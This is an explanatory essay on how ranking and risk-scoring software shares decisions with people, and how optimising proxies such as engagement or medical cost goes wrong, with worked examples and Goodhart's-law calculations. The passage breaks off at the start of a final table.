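# Designing algorithms that share decisions with people, and what goes wrong when they are optimised for proxies such as engagement

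## What is being combined, and what is being optimised

In a hybrid decision-making system, a person and a piece of software each contribute to the same decision. The most familiar case is a social media feed, where software picks a few dozen posts out of millions and the user picks which to read. A judge may look at a risk score before ruling on bail, and a doctor may look at a program's reading of a scan. An online forum may let a program remove abusive messages while human moderators handle the doubtful ones.

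The people who design such a system have an aim, such as well-informed readers or correct diagnoses, which may or may not be measurable. Software needs a numerical target, so designers choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the aim. They write it into an objective function, the formula whose value they build or train the software to raise. For a feed, the proxy is usually engagement, the user actions that a service records, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. For a risk score, it may be agreement with past decisions by judges or doctors. Much of what goes wrong with these systems comes from the difference between the aim and the proxy, and much of the rest comes from a poor division of work between the person and the software.

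### Four ways of sharing a decision

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hybrid systems, uses a notation that shows why a system might include a person. The software computes a prediction f(x) from the data x it receives. The person's prediction is h(x, z), where z stands for whatever only the person has, such as expertise, common sense or knowledge of the setting. The clearest reason to involve a person is z, and what it contains depends on how the person and the software share the work. A person can also be useful when z is empty, because people and models tend to make different mistakes.

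In a feed, the software shortlists posts and the user chooses only among those that appear on the screen. The order matters a great deal because users don't see everything in their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts. Users have information that the software lacks, including the reason for each action, what they opened the app for, and whether they regret the hour they spent on it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, gives the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. That person may like the awards, the artist or the dress, but the recorded like is the same in each case.

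When software produces a risk score, a person still makes the decision. This is the usual arrangement where the stakes are high. In medicine and the courts, according to *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (2024), software aids people and does not replace them. A defendant's score might draw on age, charge and previous arrests. The judge has all of that, has also heard the lawyers, and may have learned that the defendant missed a hearing because of a hospital stay. Similarly, a doctor has examined the patient and asked questions that no form contains.

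Software can also decide some cases alone and pass the others to a person, which researchers call deferral. It usually passes on the cases where its prediction is most uncertain, and designers try to limit the number because consulting a person takes time or money. Punzi and colleagues use content moderation as their running example. A forum is trying to catch hate speech and signs of self-harm, but receives far more messages than its staff can read. A moderator may recognise irony, know about an off-platform event that a message alludes to, or remember how the forum currently interprets a vague clause in its guidelines. But the moderator can only apply this knowledge to messages the model passes on, so an overconfident model can make errors that a person would have caught.

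The last arrangement is human review, in which the software decides and a person checks the decision and can change it. In the survey's notation, the reviewer takes the case x, the software's output and z, and returns either "accept" or "reject". Someone reviewing the removal of a post might have the author's appeal explaining the joke. Review resembles advice, since in both a person looks at a machine's output. But under review the machine's decision stands if the person does nothing, whereas a judge who ignores a risk score still has to rule.

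Many services use several of these at once. A social network shortlists posts for its users, while its moderation software removes some posts outright and sends others to staff.

### How a ranking system works

A ranking system is software that scores items for a user and shows the highest-scoring first. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the major platforms' ranking systems are much more alike than different. The best-documented system belongs to X, formerly Twitter, which has published parts of its code several times since 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through the code released in 2025, and its account closely fits the general pattern.

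Scoring every post for every user would take far too long, so the system first makes a quick, rough selection that cuts millions of posts down to a pool of candidates that a slower model can handle. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, puts a typical pool at about 500 items. X gathers some 1,700, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from about 35 sources of posts by strangers. It then drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything more than 48 hours old.

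Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each possible action on each remaining post, such as liking, commenting on or reposting it. X's default model produces 15 such probabilities per post. In Narayanan's summary, the model bases its estimates on how users similar to this user engaged with posts similar to this post. Similarity is itself mostly based on past behaviour. Two users count as similar if they have engaged with similar posts, and two posts count as similar if similar users have engaged with them. The designers put in very little theory of what people enjoy. Most of the probabilities are small. By Narayanan's figures, people engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

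The system now has a list of probabilities for each post and needs a single number to sort by. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. In an invented example with two posts and only two actions, post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment.

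| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score with both weights at 1 | Score with comments weighted 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 | 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95 |

With equal weights, A ranks slightly above B. With comments weighted 15, B ranks well above A, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same in both columns. The order flips once a comment is worth more than 1.25 likes, the comment weight w at which 0.10 + 0.02w equals 0.05 + 0.06w.

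Choosing the weights is therefore a value judgement. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) make the same distinction about X's system. Estimating how users will react is a forecasting task, while setting what each reaction is worth is a judgement that the platform makes. Forecasts can be wrong, and more data can improve them, but data about likes and comments cannot settle whether A or B ought to come first. Li and Gao also point out that a weighted sum lets one action replace another at a fixed rate. If a comment is weighted 15 times as heavily as a like, a post that loses one percentage point of comment probability can offset it with 15 points of like probability, regardless of what the two actions indicate about the post.

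Real weights are often as lopsided as the invented ones. Those that Twitter published in 2023 gave 13.5 to a reply, 1.0 to a repost and 0.5 to a like, so a reply counted for as much as 27 likes. Facebook's engineers likewise set theirs by hand. Platforms also change their weights often. Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that Twitter stored its weights apart from the code for this reason, and so had to publish them separately. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 release, all set to zero by default, and no record of the values in use, so outsiders could see which actions the system predicted but not how much each one counted. X released more in August 2026, including the parameters that weigh the different signals, according to Kumari in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts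 are ranked, filtered*. By then the weight on a reply had dropped to 5.0.

Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms would like to calculate which weights keep the most users coming back, but have no agreed way to do it. Experiments would have to be numerous, large and long, so a company can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Records of ordinary use are more plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that are hard to remove from the estimate. Even if a company solved these statistical problems, the weights would not be a purely technical matter, because the company would still have chosen to maximise user retention.

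After scoring posts, the system applies rules, many of which multiply the score. At its default settings, X's code multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow the author, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps 0.5625 of its original score. Such a rule can reverse the order of two posts, just as a weight can. If post A came from a stranger, its score would fall from 0.12 to 0.09, and B would rank above it even with both weights at 1. Other rules stop one author from filling the screen, remove posts that a classifier has marked as spam or gore, and insert advertisements.

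When the feed appears, the system logs whether the user reacts to each post or scrolls past, and the log becomes training data for the next version of the model. People pay more attention to the top of a feed, so a click on the first post partly reflects its position, and engineers have to separate that effect from the user's taste. The log contains no reactions to posts that the system left out.

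### What it means to optimise for engagement

The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" can mean several things, and Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a company pursues a metric. The top level is company goals, such as revenue or the number of people who use the service each day. The second is the targets of individual teams, which the company measures over six to twelve months against a group of users who did not receive the new features. The third is the one- to two-week experiments that determine whether a change launches. The lowest is the ranking formula with its predicted clicks, which is what "objective function" means here. Predicted clicks stand in for actual clicks, which stand in for people returning to the service, which stands in, on a generous reading, for the service being worth their time.

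A recent example at the level of launches is the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new method of gathering candidates for one category of content on TikTok. In live tests, engagement rose by about 4.1% for that category and by 0.01% overall. The report presents these gains as the method's real-world impact.

*Recommended Selves* quotes an earlier analysis in which Thorburn, Bengani and Stray state that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. The paper distinguishes a core algorithm, which is the weighted sum of engagement predictions, from the full algorithm, which also includes estimates such as whether an item is clickbait or comes from a fake account. The core algorithm still determines most of the ranking, and it relies on an assumption about what users' behaviour means.

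Economists call that assumption revealed preference, meaning that what people do shows what they want. The alternative is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. A click is evidence of revealed preference, while an answer to Facebook's survey question about whether a post was "worth your time" is evidence of stated preference. The two can differ. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the reader valued the article, and Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* observes that clickbait depends entirely on the difference between clicks and value. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the platform allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Using a measure as a target can widen such a gap, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

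Stated preferences also have weaknesses. Some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others, and people who are asked too many questions stop answering. Both kinds of evidence are proxies for the designer's aim, so a designer who replaces clicks with survey answers is still optimising for a proxy.

### Why engagement became the usual proxy

GroupLens, one of the earliest recommender systems, asked readers of Usenet forums in the 1990s to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later asked its customers to rate films with stars. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to actions that users were already taking. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories for readers based on what they had clicked before.

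Engagement is an appealing target largely because it produces so much data. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of the videos, leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million of them. No survey could collect nearly as much. Controls such as a "see less often" button also provide little data, since platform staff told Partnership on AI that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjust one. Engagement data costs almost nothing to collect, because it is a by-product of use, and it arrives within seconds for each post. A company may care more about whether its users are content in a year's time, but it has no good way to trace that back to showing them a particular post.

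Platforms also have a financial reason to optimise for engagement, because an engaged user tends to come back and see more advertisements. The experimental evidence for at least the first part is strong. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a largely chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the following three months. On Twitter, a group that had kept a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the ordinary feeds in these comparisons used many ingredients besides predicted engagement, so the experiments show the value of the whole ranking system, not of engagement predictions alone.

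But advertising cannot be the full explanation. Partnership on AI notes that engagement also dominates in practice at public-interest news organisations, including the BBC. If nobody engages with a recommender, nobody is using it, which matters to a charity or a public broadcaster as much as to a company that sells advertisements.

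## Stating the aim and choosing what to measure

Engagement may be a good proxy for one aim and a poor one for another, so a designer has to choose the aim first. A list of things to avoid is not enough, because software that maximises something needs a positive target. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, observe that a rule against promoting false information does not determine which true stories a news app should pick.

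Their own list of values for recommenders includes usefulness, well-being, free expression, safety and privacy, and some of these conflict. Suppose software can infer that a user who asks for dieting videos has an eating disorder. Showing the videos would respect the user's choice but could harm their health. Measurement can't settle which value should take priority, and the company has to decide that before it can know what to measure.

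### Turning a word into a number

Social scientists have long used methods for measuring constructs, which are things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these methods to software. One of its examples is socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from things they can observe, such as income, wealth and education. The simplest approach is to measure status by income alone, but this gives too low a score to an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

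Even a quantity as plain as height involves assumptions. If h is a person's true height, each measurement is

measurement = h + error

With a good ruler, the errors are random and centred on zero, so the average of many measurements approaches the true height, h. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging a million of these reports would give a precise but wrong answer, and the error would be larger for men. Click records have the same weakness, because collecting more of them will not correct the error if people systematically click on things they don't value.

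A measure should first of all be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when what it measures has not changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results, although his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Reliability is not sufficient, since a measure can give the same wrong answer every time. Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

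| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A measure of status should usually separate a chief executive from a barista. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover everything relevant, and nothing else? | Counting arrests as crimes misses crimes without an arrest and includes false arrests. |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A test-based model gave a low score to a teacher whom her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all praised. |
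| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else? | If a status score matched gender perfectly, it would be measuring gender. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Measurements of height should partly predict weight. |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already have good reason to believe? | People with lower measured status should tend to have worse health. |
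| Consequences | What happens when people use it? | A British benefits system could count two monthly wages as one month's income and so deny claimants money they needed. |

Validity is a matter of degree, and some of these checks can mislead. COMPAS, a commercial risk score for defendants in the United States, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It would probably agree well with other scores that rely on arrests, but only because they share the same flaw. (A judge may also care about outcomes that such a score leaves out altogether.)

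Machine-learning engineers usually test whether a model predicts the chosen outcome on data it has not seen before. That test is not one of the seven, and a model can do very well on it even when the chosen outcome is the wrong one.

### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who should get a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

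The hospitals wanted to know which patients would benefit most, and assumed it would be those who needed the most care. The developers then used the cost of care as a proxy for need. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict what the patient's care would cost the following year. The label, which is the engineers' term for the outcome a model learns to predict, was total medical spending.

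The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores, its objective function and the patients' later health records, which outsiders seldom get. Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked patients' own doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

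The study's main test was whether Black and White patients with the same score R had the same average outcome Y:

E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Whether Black and White patients with the same score had similar outcomes depended on which outcome was measured. Their costs were roughly equal. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An engineer who checked the model's predictions against cost would have found them accurate for both groups.

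When Y was illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score.

This happened because less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients who were just as ill. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but the paper lists other barriers to care, including transport, work, childcare and distrust of the health system. It also cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, in which those with Black doctors took up more preventive care.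 Because of this spending gap, an accurate forecast of cost will understate the needs of Black patients. A more powerful model trained on the same label would not have corrected this, because it would only have forecast cost more accurately.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

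They also trained three models that differed only in the label. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the label had only a modest effect on accuracy. The top 3% chosen by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending and 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 12.1% and 14.8% for those chosen by the chronic-conditions model.

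### What followed

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and they planned to build on the change in a future version.

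The study did not name the product, but an unsigned web page, *The Optum Healthcare Algorithm Bias Against Black Patients (2019)*, identifies it as Optum's Impact Pro. The page also reports that two New York State departments warned UnitedHealth Group that the product's results could be discriminatory. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, since developed for health care and piloted on models of hospital readmission, includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

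In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) also found that extra data can be harmful when the label is faulty. Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, and that where people live has little effect on how they behave. Police in that neighbourhood catch a larger share of offences, so the person who lives there has probably committed fewer of them. But a model given the neighbourhood will score that person higher, because they can expect more arrests in future. Adding the neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

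In the simplest version of the result, designers should drop an input if, among people whose other inputs are the same, it rises with the label and falls with the true outcome. Designers can rarely observe the true outcome, so they have to reason about how the label came about. Measuring how accurately a model predicts the label is no substitute for that reasoning.

### A procedure for choosing a measure

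A designer can begin by writing the aim as a claim about people that could turn out to be false. "After a month of using this feed, most people think the time was well spent" is specific enough to test, while "Our feed connects people" is too vague. The specific claim also makes it easier to see what has been left out, such as effects on people who don't use the service.

Next, the designer lists every measure that might stand in for the claim and rates each one in five respects: how close it is to the aim, how long it takes to arrive, which users and posts it covers, what it costs, and how easily someone could manipulate it. For a general-purpose feed with the aim above, reasonable ratings might be:

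| Measure | Closeness to the aim | Delay | Coverage | Cost | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Low, since people click before they know what they will get | Seconds | Most users, but only posts that reached them | Very low | High: misleading headlines, fake clicks |
| Likes | Fair, though some are a courtesy to a friend | Seconds to hours | Few posts, and mostly the more active users | Very low | High: fake accounts |
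| Watch time | Fair for entertainment, lower when people watch from habit or alarm | Minutes | Nearly all videos, little else | Very low | Fairly high: padding, withheld endings |
| Survey answers | High, if the question matches the aim | Hours to days | A small sample, and willing people only | Staff time and users' patience | Low for outsiders, but wording can tilt the answers |
| Return after a month | Fair, though people also return because their friends are there | A month | All users, but no individual post | Long experiments | Low for authors, high for a company that sends notifications |

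Reasonable people would change some of these entries. In 2012 Google treated longer viewing on YouTube as a sign that people were happier with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, has since objected that a conspiracy video can also keep people watching, by persuading them that the rest of the media is lying.

A metric that seems to include everyone can still favour the most active users, depending on how it is calculated. In a plain total of clicks, one person who clicks a hundred times counts as much as a hundred people who click once. *Social Data*, a review of research pitfalls, warns of this problem and also that two measures of user satisfaction can disagree.

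No measure in the table is both fast and close to the aim, so a designer can rank posts with a fast measure and check it on a sample against a slower, better one. The health-care study compared patients with equal scores, and the same method works for posts. Suppose that a service takes posts with an 8% predicted chance of a click and asks a random sample of users whether each was worth their time. They say yes to 60% of posts by friends and 35% of posts by strangers. A feed ranked on clicks would treat the two kinds as equal, even though users more often find posts by friends worth their time. A high overall correlation between clicks and survey answers could hide this difference.

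The sample may not need to be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the health-care data and tested the candidate labels on 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. It reports that this was enough to identify the least biased label.

Finally, the company should name who chooses the aim and the measure. Jacobs and Wallach separate disputes about how to measure an agreed aim from disputes about what the aim should be. Analysts can help with the first kind, but the second concerns values, and framing it as a choice between formulas makes it harder for the people affected to take part. If nobody is assigned to choose, the choice tends to fall to whoever writes the training code, who will probably use whatever data is already available. Even after the choice is made, the measure may become less reliable once it is used as a target.

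### The case against relying on metrics

Some researchers doubt that choosing metrics carefully is enough. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) argue that every metric is only a proxy, that people will game it, and that it will favour the short term because short-term results are easier to count. They think AI makes these old problems worse because training a model means optimising a metric.

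One of their examples shows how a metric can go wrong before anyone tries to exploit it. Researchers looked for the factors in medical records that best predicted a stroke, and found that they included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which cause strokes. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which depends on seeing a doctor and getting tests, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

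Thomas and Uminsky also object to the settings that online metrics come from. They cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compares video recommendations to a school cafeteria that keeps refilling children's plates with sweet, salty and fatty food. What the children ate would be poor evidence of what they would choose from a better menu.

Thomas and Uminsky propose using several metrics together, adding qualitative accounts such as interviews, and involving the people whom the system affects most. For example, the law firm Clifford Chance stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. But *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) points out that metrics may conflict, and that finding even one suitable metric is difficult. Thomas and Uminsky also advise against reducing the metrics to a single score, yet a ranking system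 needs a single score to sort by. Their advice is therefore better suited to deciding whether to launch or withdraw a system than to designing its ranking formula.

The main reply is that human judgement without measurement has biases too, and they are harder to find. The health-care study offers some evidence, because doctors had a say in who joined the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band would have given 26.9%. Although the doctors had their patients' records and could have corrected for the faulty label, they did so only slightly.

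This is not a clean test of unaided judgement, because the doctors were responding to the software's prompts and administrative rules also affected enrolment. The case for auditing is stronger, because the researchers could find the fault using the software's written objective and its stored score for every patient. They could also rerun the selection with a different label, which is not possible with a doctor's unrecorded impression.

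Thomas and Uminsky accept part of this. They do not want to abandon metrics, and they agree that data can correct hunches. Judgement can also correct data. For example, a principal's praise for a teacher can be a reason to doubt the teacher's test-based score. Judgements are most useful for correcting data when people write them down at the time, because others can then check whether two reviewers agree and whether they treat similar people alike.

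## Estimating how far a proxy can be pushed before it fails

Designers usually check on existing data how well a proxy matches the aim. A ranking system then searches for the posts that score highest on the proxy, and the match may not hold for those posts. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American social scientist Donald Campbell had similarly argued since 1969 that the more a number counts in social decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. The best-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

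A proxy can fail even without the cheating Campbell had in mind. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which proxies fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, lists them as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Some posts score highly partly by luck, perhaps because the model overestimated their chance of a click, so the top posts are usually not as good as their scores suggest. Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Among videos that people watch for a few minutes, longer viewing may well indicate more enjoyment, but the longest viewing times could come from people who fell asleep with the app open.

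In causal failure, the proxy and the aim are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the aim. Interesting posts attract comments, but a service that nags its users to comment will get more comments without making the posts more interesting. Adversarial failure requires someone who benefits from a higher score, such as a publisher who writes misleading headlines because the feed rewards clicks.

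### When the error is ordinary noise

The regressional case is the easiest to calculate. Let V be a post's value, meaning how well it serves the aim, and let its score on the proxy be

M = V + E

where E is an error that has nothing to do with V. Suppose that V and E both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The variances add up, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

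Now suppose that a ranking system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 posts. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.58. Its expected value follows from a standard result, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove in a slightly more general form:

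E[V | M = m] = m × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

Here the fraction is one half. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score, and the winner's expected value is 2.29. A system that could rank posts by value itself would get 3.24. The same calculation for other numbers of posts gives:

| Posts to choose from | Expected score of the winner | Expected value of the winner | Expected value if the system could rank by value |
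|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winner's value is only half its score, and the gap between them widens as the pool grows. But value also rises in every row, so more optimisation pressure still helps. Because of noise, the system achieves 29% less than perfect ranking would at every pool size.

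*Embedded Agency* describes regressional failure as apparently the easiest kind to beat, because a designer can use Bayes' rule to shrink each score towards the average. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change their order, but shrinking noisier scores more can improve it. Suppose posts' true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A new post scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and an older post scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, so the older post should come first.

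The pattern still holds when the error depends on value, as long as the two are jointly normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that expected value still grows in proportion to the score in this case if value varies more than error. The relationship between score and expected value is a straight line for jointly normal variables, so if it slopes upwards among ordinary posts, it also slopes upwards among the highest-scoring ones.

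They also found that the correlation between score and value among the selected posts falls towards zero as selection gets stricter. The surviving posts all have similar scores, so the small differences between them are a poor guide to which is best. The researchers call this decline "benign" Goodhart because value keeps rising anyway. An analyst who looked only at the correlation would raise a false alarm, so the average value of the selected posts matters more.

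### When the error has heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution because its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

If a post's score is the sum of its value and an error, both normal with variance 1, then a score of 4.58 is nearly 200 times as likely to come from 2.29 of each as from a value of 0 and an error of 4.58. Two fairly unusual results together are more likely than one very unusual result. If the error is heavy-tailed, the reverse holds at high scores. One enormous error becomes more likely than a large error combined with an exceptional value, so a very high score mostly indicates a very large error.

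Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what happens in the limit. If the error is independent of value and heavy-tailed (strictly, they need a slightly stronger condition), and the tail of value is sufficiently lighter, then

E[V | V + E ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In other words, the posts with the most extreme scores are no better on average than posts picked at random. But if value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of value and has a light enough tail, expected value grows without limit.

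An invented example of two systems shows how hard this can be to see in ordinary data. Value is normal with variance 1 in both, as before. In the first system, the error is normal with variance 3. In the second, it follows a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped with variance 3 but has heavy tails. The correlation between score and value is 0.5 in both systems.

| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
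|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

At a score of 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better one. Past a score of about 4, the expected value of the posts it scores falls steadily towards zero, the average for all posts. The designer could not have predicted this fall from a correlation calculated over all posts.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, offer a rough rule for errors with thick tails. If the overall correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would justify selecting down to about the top half, 0.99 to the top 14%, and 0.99995 to the top 1%. A feed that shows 34 posts out of 1,700 candidates keeps 2%, so it would need a correlation of about 0.9998, far higher than clicks or survey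 answers could plausibly reach. The rule is much too strict for normal errors, where a correlation of 0.71 was enough for harder selection to keep helping.

So a designer needs to know how a proxy's errors are distributed, but there is little evidence on this. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers in imitation of human judgements. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although one test on 30,000 random strings of text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores such as these suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove it, and watch time or shares may not behave the same way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users produces heavy tails.

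A simple precaution is to cap the score so that no single error can dominate, but value may be heavy-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that would ignore huge gains and losses if its designers capped its reward. Similarly, a feed that capped the number of shares it counted would treat a vital public warning like any other popular post.

### When a higher score means lower value

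Independent errors can at most cancel the gains from selection, but if the worst posts have the largest errors, the selected posts can be worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where value is never negative and low-value items tend to have the largest errors. As the score threshold m rises, the expected value of the selected items falls towards zero, the lowest possible value, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes how quickly the tail of the error thins out. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts expected value to a quarter. A news feed might resemble this case if people who invent stories are freer to make them exciting.

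A proxy can fail under strict selection even if its errors average zero at every level of value. Kwa and colleagues describe such a proxy, which is exact for very good and very bad items but has normally distributed errors for middling ones. The top scores then come almost entirely from middling items with large errors, and stricter selection stops helping.

Extremal failure can reduce value even without any error. Suppose that the value of spending h hours a day on an app is 2h − h². It rises to 1 at one hour, returns to 0 at two hours and falls to −3 at three. If nearly all users currently spend less than an hour, the data will show that more time is better for everyone. A system that raises use to three hours will then do harm that the data gave no warning of, because no one had used the app for that long.

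Two averages matter for causal failure. E[V | C = c] is the average value of posts that happened to get c comments, which an analyst can calculate from the records. E[V | do(C = c)] is the average value of posts if the service causes them to have c comments. When interesting posts attract comments, the first average rises with c. The second may stay flat, and it will fall if the service gets comments by pestering people. Only an experiment that changes the number of comments can reliably measure the second average.

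A feed can also change its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm whose recommendations shift its user's preferences, and found that optimising the measure could be harmful even in this simple set-up. They conclude that testing on a fixed dataset is not enough, because the data cannot show how users will change in response to recommendations.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

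Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that perfectly measures everything it includes but omits some things people value. In their model, people care about L attributes, and the proxy includes only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is always better, but each has a minimum, and all of them draw on limited resources, such as users' attention or screen space. The designer sets the proxy once, and the software then raises it as far as it can.

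They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the software could lower it a little without reducing the objective function, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective function includes. That would increase the objective, so the process could not yet have settled.

This doesn't prove that people are worse off, because the gains might outweigh the losses. A second theorem gives two conditions under which total value falls. First, moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad overall, which is typical when attributes have diminishing returns. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The software can then eventually push total value below any chosen level if that attribute's minimum is low enough, and a better optimisation algorithm doesn't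 prevent this.

Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that the feed starts with diversity and well-being at 6 each, that no attribute can go below zero, and that the software treats the attributes within each pair equally:

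| Stage | Revenue + engagement quality (the objective) | Diversity + well-being (omitted) | Total value |
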